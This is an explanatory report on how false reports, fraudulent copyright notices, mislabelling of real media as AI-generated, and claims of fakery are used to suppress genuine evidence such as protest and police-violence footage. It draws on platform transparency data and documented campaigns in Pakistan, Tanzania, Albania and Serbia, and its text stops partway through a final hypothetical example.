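# Misuse of harm-reporting and provenance systems against genuine evidence

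## How platforms flag harmful and fake media, and how genuine evidence gets caught

Social media platforms remove posts that break their rules or the law, and in recent years the largest ones have also begun to label AI-generated posts. Platforms find harmful posts through automated scanning and complaints from users, companies and authorities. To detect AI-generated media, they rely on creators' declarations, hidden watermarks, signed records attached to the file, and software that guesses from the picture or sound alone.

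These systems can also affect genuine evidence, meaning an authentic photograph, video or recording that bears on a real event. False complaints can get it removed, a false mark can make it look synthetic, and an unsupported claim that "this is AI" can lead people to disbelieve it. Anyone embarrassed by the evidence has a reason to use these tactics.

In a hypothetical case, a bystander films two police officers beating a man who is already on the ground, and posts the forty-second phone video that evening with the street and date in the caption. The video is genuine. Over the next few days, half a dozen systems may process it, none of them designed to decide whether the officers did wrong.

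### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest way to flag a post is the report button. A user picks a reason from a menu, such as graphic violence or harassment, and software or a moderator compares the post with the rules, then leaves it up, limits its reach, covers it with a warning or deletes it. A false report is a complaint that material breaks a rule or law when it does not, whether the sender is mistaken or lying. Mass reporting is the organised version, in which many accounts, coordinated or automated, report one target to get it removed. Platforms also give priority to reports from certain organisations, known as trusted flaggers, either by choice or because they are required to. Footage of a beating is violent by nature, so even a careful moderator has to consider whether it breaks the rules.

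A notice is a formal legal request for a platform to remove material. The sender identifies the post and the right or law at stake, such as copyright or the rules on intimate images, and the platform either removes the post or refuses and risks having to defend that decision. Someone who didn't film a bystander's footage can claim to own it, and the platform usually has no record of who filmed it. Platforms have an incentive to remove the post because ignoring a valid notice can make them liable, while wrongly deleting someone's video tends to have few consequences for them.

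The platform may also decide, without any complaint, that the clip is synthetic and put a short AI label on or below the post. It bases this decision on the file, its metadata and the uploader's own declaration. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026 and found that all four now apply such labels automatically. Instagram checks for output from Meta's own AI tools and for industry-standard signals. X does not publish its method. YouTube lists three triggers on its help page, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*: use of its own AI tools, signed metadata in the file, and detection by its internal system.

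Platforms often fail to label AI-generated media. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files from ten popular generators, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads. Wrong labels can also be hard to remove. According to MacRumors' *YouTube Will Now Automatically Label AI Videos Even When Creators Don't* (2026), YouTube lets creators correct a wrong label unless YouTube's own AI tools made the video or signed metadata marks it as fully AI-generated. That exception makes sense when the metadata is right, but if a badly built editing app has written a false record into the bystander's clip, the uploader can't correct the label.

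Instagram removes or demotes some of the posts it tags as synthetic media, rather than only captioning them. In the EU's public database of moderation decisions, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 99.97% of Instagram's decisions on posts with this tag were removals or demotions. The database does not separate out posts that only received a label, so the figure does not show that labelled posts nearly always disappear.

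An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound that a matching decoder can read. AI companies embed one in their generators' output, and the decoder reports whether a file contains it, sometimes with an identifying number. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that checks uploaded images and audio for SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, and for OpenAI's signed metadata. If the tool finds neither, it gives no verdict, since people can strip such signals. It should therefore give no verdict on a frame of the bystander's clip. Because it also gives none on a fake from a generator that adds no watermark, the result doesn't help the bystander show that the clip is genuine.

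Content credentials offer something more positive. They are an open standard for provenance, meaning information about where a media file came from and how it was changed, and the group behind them is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. A camera, editing program or AI service attaches a manifest to the file: a signed block of statements, such as which device captured the scene or which tool altered it. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, set out how a validator checks one:

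1. It confirms that the file carries a signed manifest.
2. It confirms that the signer holds a valid certificate on a trusted list.
3. It computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's exact contents, and compares it with the hash in the manifest.

If everything in a provenance check matches, it establishes only that the file has not changed since somebody signed it. Whether the record's statements are accurate depends on the signer and on how secure the signing device was. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that a valid record also cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene is true. Some recent cameras and phones, including Google's Pixel 10, write these records, called manifests, at capture. Even if a bystander owns one, the record may be lost when the file is shared. OpenAI lists uploads, screenshots, resizing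 and format changes among the things that can destroy it.

Detectors are programs that estimate from the content alone whether a file is AI-generated. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 of them: commercial services, free open-source models, and general-purpose AI models that users can ask to judge an image. Depending on the product, the result is a category, a score or a written verdict. A detector needs no cooperation from whoever made the file, so a newsroom, a police press office and an online commenter can all check the same file, and they may well get different answers.

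### Most flagged clips can be genuine

Each of these systems can miss a fake or harmful post, or produce a false positive by wrongly flagging a genuine or permitted item as fake or harmful. Audits tend to count the misses. Rijsbosch and colleagues report, for instance, that only 14 of the 43 deepfakes they found under search terms such as "war" and "flood" carried a platform label. Platforms could reduce misses by flagging more posts, but this will usually catch more genuine material too. The same researchers note that the Digital Services Act, the EU law that encourages large platforms to label such content, gives no guidance on mislabelling.

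An attacker who targets genuine evidence produces false positives on purpose. But the arithmetic is unkind to genuine clips before anyone attacks. Let π be the base rate, the share of all clips that are fake. Let d be the detection rate, the share of fakes that the detector flags, and f the false positive rate, the share of genuine clips that it flags. Out of all clips, the detector flags πd that are fake and (1 − π)f that are genuine. The genuine share of everything flagged is then

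$$G = \frac{(1-\pi)\,f}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\,f}$$

Suppose people upload 10,000 clips about some event, 2% of them fake, and the platform runs a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. The detector flags 190 of the 200 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 genuine clips, so 72% of the 680 flagged clips are genuine.

The example assumes a fairly good detector. Young and colleagues put the accuracy of proprietary detectors at around 95% on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, though they describe that as speculation. Off-the-shelf tools do worse. Detection also depends on how a file has been handled. Jia and colleagues review a test in which established methods recognised between 0.1% and 46.3% of fakes that had been re-digitised, for example by photographing a screen. If the detection rate in the example drops to 50% and nothing else changes, genuine clips rise to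 83% of those flagged.

The result depends on the base rate. Using the same two error rates, *Who Wrote This?* (2026) finds that a flag on an essay is right about 16% of the time when 1% of essays are AI-generated, and 95% of the time when half are. Of the 400 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected under their risk-related search terms, 11% were deepfakes, which is probably an undercount because annotators needed clear visual signs. At 11%, the genuine share of flagged clips falls to about 30%. But those posts came from searches on contentious topics, and the researchers warn against reading the figure as a platform-wide rate. The 2% figure is therefore an illustration, and the true rate is likely to vary with the topic and the week.

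A lower false positive rate helps a great deal. At 1% instead of 5%, 98 of the 288 clips flagged from the same 10,000 are genuine, or about a third. Buyers cannot work out a detector's false positive rate from the vendor's headline accuracy. The test set that Deshmukh and colleagues built has 79 fake images and 21 real ones, so a program that always answers "fake" scores 79% accuracy while mislabeling every real image.

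The formula describes averages, but an attacker needs only one particular clip flagged and can keep trying until a false positive on that clip is almost certain. If attackers got 50 chosen genuine clips flagged in the example above, the genuine share of flagged clips would rise from 72% to 74%. Nobody watching the totals would notice, because the attack would look like a few more honest errors.

### Removal, relabelling and doubt

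Attackers have different aims, the crudest of which is to get a clip taken offline or at least keep it from reaching people. False reports and false notices are direct ways to do this.

Relabelling leaves the clip up but changes what viewers think it is. The attacker targets provenance signals, for example through watermark forgery, which puts a valid watermark on material that the watermark's owner never marked. Another method is a reversal attack, which inverts a provenance signal so that real media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear real. Relabelling can be more useful to the attacker than deletion, because deletion suggests that somebody wanted the clip gone, while an AI label on a bystander's video casts suspicion on the bystander.

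People can cast doubt on a genuine video without tampering with it. A police union, or a friendly account with no visible tie to it, can say the video is AI-generated, and some people will believe it. In *Deep Fakes*, a paper first posted in July 2018 and published in the *California Law Review* in 2019, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by calling true evidence fake because convincing fakes are known to exist. Most of the paper concerns fakes that persuade people of things that never happened. They also observed that the liar's dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so a successful awareness campaign also primes people to doubt real recordings.

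Denials of this kind can be plausible without AI. Goldstein and Lohn (2024), in *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*, cite a Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, who called images of police violence in Catalonia "fake photos". AI adds a ready explanation of how the supposed fake was made. They argue that better detectors only partly fix this, because some fakes will always slip through, and a liar can then point out that the absence of a flag proves nothing. Experiments are needed to find out how many people such a denial persuades.

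These aims reinforce each other. Someone denying the evidence can cite a false AI label as support, and a loud denial prompts sincere viewers to file reports.

An attacker can benefit from suppressing genuine evidence for only a few days. Suppose mass reporting takes down a clip of police officers on Friday night and a moderator restores it on Tuesday. By then, the police have issued their account, the local paper has run it without pictures, and the people who might have recognised the officers have stopped looking. The platform can record the case as an error that it fixed. *Deep Fakes* describes how a similar delay could happen without a platform, if editors hold back real, disturbing footage while they check whether it is fake. Young and colleagues add that attackers could overload a validation service just before a time-sensitive disinformation campaign, so that nobody can check anything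 in time. Goldstein and Lohn point out that a video stays the same while detection methods improve, so the truth about it may become more certain with time. This helps courts and historians much more than voters, who have to decide by election day.

### Honest mistakes and unfair captions

Many false positives involve no bad faith. A viewer may report the bystander's clip because it upset her and she thinks it breaks the rules. The beaten man's brother may ask for its removal because he does not want their mother to see it. Others examine real footage carefully and sincerely conclude that it is fake. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members judge whether media are AI-made. On 285 posts with a verified answer, members mistook 55 of the 166 real posts for AI and missed 24 of the 119 AI posts. Photographs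 produced the most false positives. People on such a forum expect fakes, so their false-positive rate of one third is probably higher than that of ordinary viewers, but they were making an effort and had no obvious stake in the answer.

An unfounded report has the same outcome for the bystander whether it is a lie or a sincere mistake. The difference matters to anyone designing a remedy, because a penalty for lying does nothing about sincere mistakes and may deter people with valid complaints. A moderator reading a single report cannot tell whether the sender is lying or sincerely worried, but two hundred near-identical reports within ten minutes suggest a coordinated campaign.

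An authentic clip can also be presented misleadingly. Suppose the bystander's caption gives the wrong date, or the recording starts just after the man threw a bottle. Viewers may then draw a false conclusion from genuine footage. Young and colleagues describe a related trick, in which an attacker edits the unsigned date in an authentic picture's metadata so that a past catastrophe seems to be happening now. Jia and colleagues treat the origin of a file and the truth of what people claim about it as separate questions that need separate evidence. A misleading caption or cut calls for a correction or the missing footage, but an AI label on the clip would be false. A police spokesman who says that the video leaves out the previous minute may have a point, and he can publish that minute, but he would be wrong to call the video AI-generated, whatever the missing minute shows.

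## How false reports get genuine material removed

The platform decides whether to remove a reported video, and most genuine footage breaks no rule, so a false report works only if software or a moderator makes a mistake. People who want footage gone therefore target the steps where mistakes are most likely. On the large platforms, a report goes through roughly the same steps: the platform sorts it, software or a moderator decides on it, the uploader's account may get a penalty mark called a strike, and the uploader can appeal.

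### From report to ban

Someone who reports material doesn't have to prove anything. A friend of the officers in the bystander's video could report it for graphic violence, or for something much worse that doesn't appear in it.

The platform then decides which reports to handle first. A post that hundreds of people report within an hour looks more urgent than one reported by a single person, which is the main reason to send reports in bulk. Category also matters, since a report of child abuse should be handled before a report of spam. CEETV's *Wave of Instagram account closures and restrictions in Albania* (2026) cites technology experts who told the news organisation BIRN that copyright complaints may also get a faster response than other reports.

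More serious categories of violation also carry heavier penalties. The clearest recent account of Meta's system is *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can disable an account after a single violation if it is serious enough, such as posting child sexual exploitation material or a credible threat of violence. The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case, many from people who said Meta had permanently disabled their accounts over child exploitation material they had never posted. These comments are the users' own claims and don't show that false reports caused the bans, but they do show how much a user can lose through a single wrong decision in such a category.

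A moderator who checks a reported account sees only part of it. Meta told the Board that its reviewers look at the profile picture, the name, the strike history and a limited number of recent posts. An earlier wrongful strike can therefore count against the account in the next review.

Automated matching can also spread mistakes. Platforms keep digital fingerprints of some of the material they remove, so software can block further copies. If a moderator wrongly removes the bystander's video and the platform stores its fingerprint, copies on other people's accounts can disappear without anyone reporting them. Some platforms let copyright owners register their works for similar matching, so a person who falsely claims to own the footage can get copies removed in the same way.

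Meta's strikes expire after a year. The first usually brings only a warning, but with later ones an Instagram account loses features such as live video. Once an account reaches a set number of strikes, Meta disables it. For most violations, Meta gives no strike if the post is more than 90 days old, which protects old archives but not an account covering a protest now.

Suppose an account has published 250 genuine clips in the past 90 days and someone reports each of them once. If reviewers wrongly remove only 2%, the account loses five clips and may get five strikes in the same week. If five strikes lead to a ban, the other 245 clips disappear too, although reviewers judged them correctly.

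An appeal can undo all this, but slowly. Allen Polyakov, a gaming creator on TikTok, told the Los Angeles Times in *‘I need my girlfriend off TikTok’* that he won most of his appeals, but each video stayed down for 48 to 72 hours, and by then the trend had often passed. Trista Hendren, a publisher of feminist books, told Kayser-Bril in *The Insta-mafia*, an investigation for the research group AlgorithmWatch, that formal appeals to Facebook lead nowhere and only a personal contact helps. People with true complaints may also need a personal contact. In the Oversight Board's case, Meta dealt with the threats against a journalist only after she complained to Meta employees she knew.

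### Volunteers, scripts and account thieves

On 31 August 2020 Facebook suspended 103 Pages, 78 Groups, 453 Facebook accounts and 107 Instagram accounts, which it attributed to individuals in Pakistan. It shared more than half of this network with the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of social media. The Observatory's report, *Reporting for Duty* (Grossman, Ewald et al., 2020), found that the network had run a volunteer mass-reporting campaign since May of that year. The campaign targeted members of the Ahmadi religious minority and critics of Islam, the Pakistani government and the military.

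Administrators chose targets in small private groups, one of which had three members. They then posted links in larger groups, with up to 80 profiles in a single post. The links opened Facebook's reporting form, and some posts asked members to report several parts of one account, such as the profile photo and the cover photo. Two groups told members to report only from fake accounts and to keep at least two of them. Members don't seem to have earned anything for reporting, and they wrote about duty to their country and their religion.

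Some members automated their reporting with Auto Reporter, a Chrome extension with more than 2,000 users. Its page in Google's store warned against malicious use and added that Facebook screens reports anyway. But its developer said on Facebook that he had made it for use against "anti-Islamic, anti-Pakistani" accounts.

It is much less clear whether the campaign worked. Members boasted of more than 200 successes, and Grossman and colleagues found 208 targeted profiles offline, but they could not tell whether the reports were the reason. Many of those profiles used deliberately insulting fake names, which Facebook's rules forbid, so one honest report might have been enough to remove them. The researchers give no total number of targets, so a success rate cannot be calculated. Two of the better-known targets, the human rights activist Mohammad Jibran Nasir and an Ahmadi association, were still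 online. The suspended Groups had 1.1 million members, but not all of them filed reports, since that number includes fans of the Indian Army, and the researchers could not explain why they were part of the network.

Other groups file false reports to steal accounts and sell them. Kayser-Bril followed a Telegram group of a few dozen teenagers, most of them apparently in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, who used simple scripts to report Instagram users hundreds of times, usually for spam, impersonation or self-harm. One 16-year-old member said that once Facebook had suspended an account, he would convince the company that it was his and then sell it for 20 to 50 dollars. Buyers were interested in the accounts' followers.

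One of their targets was a Dutch teenager with more than 20,000 followers, whom Kayser-Bril calls Emma. He interviewed her because her username had appeared in the Telegram group, and two days later her account was gone. Because the threat came before the removal, this is better evidence than a boast made afterward. It still isn't proof, since Facebook declined to answer detailed questions on the record and said only that it had invested heavily in detecting coordinated and automated reporting.

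Kayser-Bril also examined a second group, based in Pakistan, which sold a Facebook reporting extension for 10 dollars a licence and supplied a list of targets with it. He counted about 400 targets in forty countries, including Ahmadis, atheists, feminists and journalists. One target, an atheist in Belfast, could not find out whether the group had reported him. Facebook tells people nothing about the reports against them, which makes every case in this section harder to prove.

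### Copyright claims on other people's work

False copyright complaints require fewer people. In Tanzania, a network that supported the government copied text and images from its critics' tweets onto websites and backdated the copies. Fake accounts then complained to Twitter that the critics had copied the websites. The complaints relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that American platforms apply worldwide. Stanford Internet Observatory's *The New Copyright Trolls* describes the scheme. Twitter announced in December 2021 that it had suspended the 268 accounts behind it.

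In this case, the link between complaints and removals is well supported. Stanford Internet Observatory concluded that the operation got Twitter to suspend at least two of the targeted accounts, which Twitter later reinstated. One well-known Tanzanian activist, who tweeted as Kigogo, lost his account after allegedly more than 300 complaints, according to The Conversation's *Social media are being hijacked to subtly suppress opposing voices*. It is less certain who ran the network. Many of its African personas had earlier been Russian ones, so whoever ran it may have outsourced part of the work to a Russian-speaking country.

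Contesting a copyright complaint could also be dangerous, because the accused has to share personal information and at least one of the targets relied on anonymity for safety. Someone in that position can either leave the complaint unanswered or risk exposure. The BBC's *Tanzania 'using Twitter's copyright policy to silence activists'* put Kigogo's story under the heading "They wanted to unmask me". Anyone who films the police anonymously faces the same choice.

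A complainant can also pretend to be the real author. In January 2021 the web host DigitalOcean received two complaints that Ghana Business News had republished an investigation of Kenya's gambling industry without permission. Both came from email addresses that purported to belong to the investigation's authors. DigitalOcean took the whole news site offline for about four hours, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How U.S. copyright law and fake Gmail accounts were used to censor* (2021).

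The largest recent case is in Albania, where protests against a luxury development on the protected coast began in late May 2026 and grew into a wider movement against corruption. Instagram became one of the main places to document the protests. In August, people who had posted photographs and videos of them began to receive copyright complaints, including against material they said they had filmed themselves. CEETV reports that some of the removed material was restored after appeals.

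Repro Uncensored said in a press release dated 31 August, *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution*, that it had confirmed dozens of cases, most of which seemed to involve coordinated copyright reports. Some accounts received several notices within minutes, and when people set up new profiles, those were reported too. The group also says that one person who had filed reports admitted to taking $1,800 in cryptocurrency to bring down several accounts. If that is true, someone paid to silence those accounts, but the claim rests on Repro Uncensored's word, and no one has said publicly who paid.

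Within roughly 24 hours on 2 and 3 September, Instagram disabled dozens of accounts connected with the protests, including that of an opposition member of parliament. Protesters and politicians put the total at 100 or even more than 200, but nobody has independently confirmed a figure. On 4 September Meta told BIRN that it had removed some of the accounts incorrectly and had restored some. SafeJournalists Network's *Meta must urgently clarify recent restrictions affecting media and public-interest accounts* points out that Meta did not say how many, what had caused the errors, or whether abusive reports had played a part. A day later, the Instagram account of Euronews Albania and the Facebook page of Citizens.al, an outlet that had been reporting on the suspensions, also became inaccessible.

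The Albanian evidence is clearer for the individual posts than for the wave of disabled accounts. The users received copyright complaints, so the immediate cause of the removals is clear, and the restoration of the posts supports their claim that the complaints were false. Meta has admitted mistakes in disabling the accounts but has not explained them. Activists and opposition figures blamed the government. The European Federation of Journalists' *Social media platforms must protect media and public-interest accounts from coordinated manipulation*, a joint statement by press freedom groups, warns that no verified evidence identifies who was responsible or shows that all the accounts were disabled by the same method.

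### Suspensions that nobody has explained

Someone seems to have found a way to get Serbian Instagram accounts suspended by flooding them with followers, possibly without filing any reports. In November 2025, accounts of protesting students gained thousands of followers in a short time, and Instagram then suspended several of them. Global Voices' *Similar type of bot attacks target Instagram profiles of Serbian student movement* (2025) describes a nearly simultaneous attack on independent media in North Macedonia. *Instagram sabotage*, by the digital rights group SHARE Foundation, records that Instagram suspended more than 20 accounts of Serbian media outlets, journalists and activists, including a photojournalist's, between 16 and 18 January 2026. On the evening of 22 January, the broadcaster N1 and the magazine Radar each gained around 23,000 followers in one hour.

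The attackers probably bought or ran fake accounts, made their targets look as if they were cheating, and relied on Meta's software to suspend them. ARTICLE 19's *Rising bot attacks on independent media Instagram accounts* states as fact that the surges led Meta to suspend the accounts automatically. SHARE Foundation is justifiably more cautious. It collected testimonies from twenty affected users for a follow-up, also called *Instagram Sabotage*, and the pattern has exceptions. Instagram suspended CRTA, a civic organisation, although its account had no surge of followers, while the news site Zoomer had a surge and kept its account. The foundation could not say whether the fake accounts also filed reports. The European Federation of Journalists and its partners say that malicious reporting contributed to the Serbian suspensions, but they don't explain how they know.

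Meta told Radio Free Europe that it had reinstated accounts it had suspended incorrectly, according to The Geopost. Most of the users who spoke to SHARE Foundation eventually reached a human reviewer, who promptly restored the account, but almost none of them ever got a clear reason for the suspension. The false-reporting attacks usually began on Friday evenings, when both the newsroom and the platform are slower to respond.

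Platforms also remove protest accounts in cases with no known connection to attackers. In October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement against Donald Trump. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes the suspension as one of many bans, often of queer and progressive accounts, for which Meta gave no clear reason. Nobody has shown that false reports caused them. In the same month Meta restricted posts and accounts that covered a Delhi Police crackdown on protesters, citing India's IT Rules, the government's regulations for online platforms. *Now, Meta restricts reportage on Delhi Police crackdown on protesters* (Ali, 2026) names four outlets and two independent journalists among those affected. If the government requested these restrictions, better defences against false user reports would not reverse them.

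### Do enough reports remove anything?

Many creators believe that a video will come down once enough people report it, regardless of its content. TikTok denied this in July 2021, saying that mass reporting neither triggers automatic removal nor makes its moderators more likely to remove a post. It also said that algorithms handle certain categories of content, though human moderators review reported posts.

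The Los Angeles Times found that people who write mass-reporting tools disagree about what false reports can do. One, who said he was a 14-year-old from Denmark, insisted that his program works only on videos that break the rules. Another thought that false reports could at most stop an account from posting for a few minutes while TikTok checked. A third said that his tool had removed videos that broke no rule, until TikTok fixed the bug it relied on. A user of such tools said that they could take down almost anything that wasn't extremely popular. Sellers have a motive to exaggerate what their tools can do, and the first two developers have a motive to play down the harm. The newspaper's technical reviews suggested that some of the tools were not simply fake. Francesco Bailo, who studies digital media at the University of Technology Sydney, thought that they had possibly worked when they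 were first written, but that nobody seemed to be maintaining them.

Creators' accounts suggest that false reports get genuine videos removed, but they don't prove it. Polyakov says that TikTok removed videos of him playing the game Fortnite, citing nudity or sexual activity, and that strangers came into his live streams to brag about having reported them. An automatic classifier could have made the same error without any reports, and the strangers could have taken credit for it. Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, interviewed creators who had been mass reported and found that the attacks left them with few places to turn and restricted their access to the platform's support. Such interviews can show how an attack affects a creator's life and work, but not how often attacks succeed, because they leave out people whom attackers reported without any effect.

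The strongest evidence that the volume of reports can matter comes from Twitter. In late 2021 it introduced a rule that let people request the removal of photos or videos of themselves posted without their consent. Far-right groups promptly used the rule against activists who had published pictures of white nationalist rallies, which were genuine evidence. Twitter then admitted that it had mistakenly suspended accounts after a flood of "coordinated and malicious reports", and that its enforcement teams had made several errors. Techdirt, which covered the admission in *Twitter Admits It Messed Up In Suspending Accounts Under Its New Policy*, had predicted the abuse because the rule depended so much on subjective judgement. Twitter itself linked the flood to the wrong decisions, but it did not say that its software counted reports. The more natural reading is that overloaded reviewers, working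 with a vague new rule, got more of them wrong.

That suggests a way in which TikTok and its critics could both be partly right. Suppose a single review wrongly removes a permitted video with probability *p*, and that the reports lead to *n* separate reviews whose errors are independent. The chance that at least one review removes the video is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 1%, one review removes the video 1% of the time, 50 reviews about 40% of the time, and 200 reviews 87% of the time, even if moderators ignore the number of reports. The formula overstates the danger, because reviewers who apply the same rules to the same video tend to reach the same answer. If the platform merges all the reports into one review, the chance stays at 1% however many people complain. But merging duplicates doesn't help an account whose enemies report a different post each time, as in the example of the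 250 protest clips.

Contrary to popular belief, some heavily reported accounts survive, and even some toolmakers don't claim that they can remove everything. TikTok's denial, however, covers only its own moderators in 2021, and outsiders can't check it without access to its moderation system. It also doesn't cover Instagram or copyright complaints. The number of reports may matter least for copyright complaints. In Ghana, two emails from impostors were enough to take a whole news site offline.

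## What moderation data show about false reports

Nobody knows what share of the reports platforms receive is false. The campaigns in Pakistan, Tanzania and Albania came to light because victims complained or researchers found the organisers, so they show that false reporting happens but not how often. To measure the rate, someone would have to draw reports at random and check each one against the material and the rules. Platforms could do this, but they mostly publish totals of notices, removals and appeals. YouTube, unlike most, also publishes how many copyright claims it judged to be false.

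### Copyright claims on YouTube

When YouTube's reviewers reject a copyright request, they record why. They label it "abuse" if they think the sender deliberately made a false claim of ownership, and "invalid request" if the sender seems to have misunderstood copyright law or left out necessary details. Results for July to December 2023 differ a good deal among the three tools for submitting requests. Anyone can use the public webform, but YouTube limits access to the other two.

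| Tool | Video removed | Judged abusive | Judged invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public webform | 86.30% | 6.17% | 6.48% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 94.93% | 0.96% | 4.04% |
| Enterprise Webform | 98.60% | 0.00% | 1.34% |

The webform's abuse rate was higher in the first half of 2021, at 8.6%, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. It has since levelled off, and TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* again puts it at more than 6% for 2025. The same article reports about 267,000 objections from uploaders, equal to 9.9% of webform removals, which implies some 2.7 million removals. YouTube must therefore have rejected at least 160,000 webform requests as abusive in 2025.

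All of those requests failed. If an impostor fools the reviewers, YouTube counts the request as an ordinary removal, so the 6% covers only the attempts its staff noticed. Staff may also have mistaken some honest claimants for liars. YouTube names four common types of abuser: impersonators, competitors, "reputation managers" who want allegedly defamatory videos gone, and "backdaters" who pretend to have published first, as the Tanzanian network did on Twitter. It doesn't say how many requests come from each, or how many of the targeted videos showed real events.

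Uploaders' objections are a poor guide to the false claims that succeeded. An uploader who thinks a removal was wrong can send a counter-notification, a legal request to restore the video. In the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of these to the claimant and rejected most of the others, some for weak arguments such as "I gave credit to the copyright owner". But YouTube also rejects counter-notifications that lack the sender's address, so someone who filmed the police anonymously may not appear in the figures, even with a good case.

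Content ID, YouTube's automatic matching system, made 2.5 billion claims in 2025. Uploaders disputed 0.51% of them, or 12.8 million, and won 67.42% of these disputes, roughly 8.7 million. An uploader wins when the claimant withdraws or doesn't answer within 30 days, so some of the claims they defeated may have been sound. In more than 90% of all claims, rights holders chose to earn money from the video, which leaves it online.

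A single careless entry in Content ID can still harm genuine evidence. YouTube describes a news channel that uploaded public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover and ended up making claims against everyone else who had used it, including NASA. A broadcaster could similarly cause a claim against the bystander by showing the clip in a bulletin and registering the whole bulletin as its own work.

### Notices under the Digital Services Act

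Outside copyright, the main public figures come from the EU. Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a platform of material they consider illegal. Platforms log their moderation decisions in a public database and also publish totals in periodic reports, which since the second half of 2025 have followed a common template. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the two records for that half-year. For actions that followed Article 16 notices, the numbers should match:

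| Platform | Actions in the platform's report | Actions in the EU database |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 418,761 | 210,933 |
| X | 388,095 | none |
| Facebook | 155,213 | 186,213 |
| TikTok | 95,993 | 59,412 |
| Instagram | 89,275 | 81,599 |
| Snapchat | 2,961 | 1,755,538 |
| Pinterest | 1,362 | 335 |
| LinkedIn | 484 | 24,570 |

Snapchat's two figures differ by a factor of almost 600. X has no entries in this category because it logs its decisions as responses to notices of an unspecified type. Calculating the share of notices that platforms accept would first require deciding which count of accepted notices to trust.

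Trusted flaggers can account for only a small fraction of these removals. The platforms' own reports attribute 3,487 actions to them, compared with about 1.15 million to Article 16 notices from everyone else. A careless or captured trusted flagger could still seriously damage one protest movement.

Calculating an acceptance rate also requires the number of notices received, which Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, publishes for its social network Tumblr. It lists 120 notices for July to December 2025, including 38 about hate speech and 26 about terrorism. In its report for the previous half-year, Automattic explains that it separates actions against illegal content from actions under its own guidelines. This is sensible because a notice can wrongly claim that content is illegal but still identify content that breaks the guidelines. However, 120 notices are far too few to support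 an estimate for Instagram or TikTok.

The EU counts also leave out much of what the attackers in the previous section did. Article 16 covers claims that something is illegal, so the counts may not include a complaint that the bystander's video breaks a platform's own rule on graphic violence. Platforms can also change the number of notices by making the form easier or harder to find and fill in. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram don't offer users a simple way to report illegal content, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

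Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. According to the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks (2026), Meta's latest EU reports show that user reports of child sexual exploitation on Instagram rose by about 22% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while reports in every major category on Facebook fell by double-digit percentages. The totals alone don't show whether the rise reflects more abuse, more alert users, or more people filing the most damaging accusation they can think of. The last explanation would fit users' complaints to the Oversight Board that they were banned for material they had never posted.

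### Why an unsuccessful report may be true

A report that led to no action is not necessarily false. Google Search received about 5 billion copyright removal requests in 2025 and removed roughly 54% of the links. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* (2025) reports that another 35% concerned pages that Google hadn't indexed, so there was nothing to remove, and Google blocked those addresses in advance. Microsoft accepted 99.71% of the 254.7 million links that people asked it to remove from Bing between January and June 2026, but that figure excludes requests that it found noncompliant in a preliminary review. The gap between the two rates may therefore have little to do with the honesty of the people complaining.

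Older evidence from Twitter shows how genuine reports can fail to bring action. In November 2014 Twitter let Women, Action, and the Media (WAM!), a North American nonprofit, collect harassment reports and pass them on for special attention, much like a trusted flagger today. In *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter*, Matias, Johnson and colleagues (2015) tracked the 811 reports WAM! received in three weeks. WAM!'s reviewers judged 317 genuine and opened 161 cases with Twitter, which suspended 70 accounts, warned 18 and deleted one. Only 11% of the original reports led to action.

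The other 89% included reports that WAM! declined to pursue because they showed no sign of gender-related harassment, and reports from people who had simply read something offensive. WAM! had already vetted the reports about the publication of private information, but Twitter rejected 13 of them and acted on only seven. WAM!'s reviewers thought this was because harassers posted an address, deleted it and left the victim with a screenshot, which Twitter didn't accept as evidence.

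Some senders did act in bad faith. Matias and colleagues describe a "false flagger", who reports an account to silence or intimidate its owner, a "report troll", who invents a story of harassment to waste reviewers' time, and a "spewer", who uses the form to insult them. These are composite portraits, so they show that such people existed but not how many there were. The researchers also found 27 accounts named as harassers in some reports and as victims in others. They suggest that some of these people may have been on both sides of a quarrel and others may have been targets of false reports.

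Some false reports have no intended victim. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) counts 838 AI-generated copyright notices that a company called Enforcity sent in the second half of 2025 about material WordPress.com didn't host. Automattic suspects that Enforcity's clients pay by the report. Nobody lost a post because of these notices, but any measure of false reports would include all 838.

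### One set of totals, two crowds

Suppose a platform's published data for one week show 1,000 reports (each about a different video), 400 removals, and 20 videos restored on appeal. Two very different groups of users could have produced these figures.

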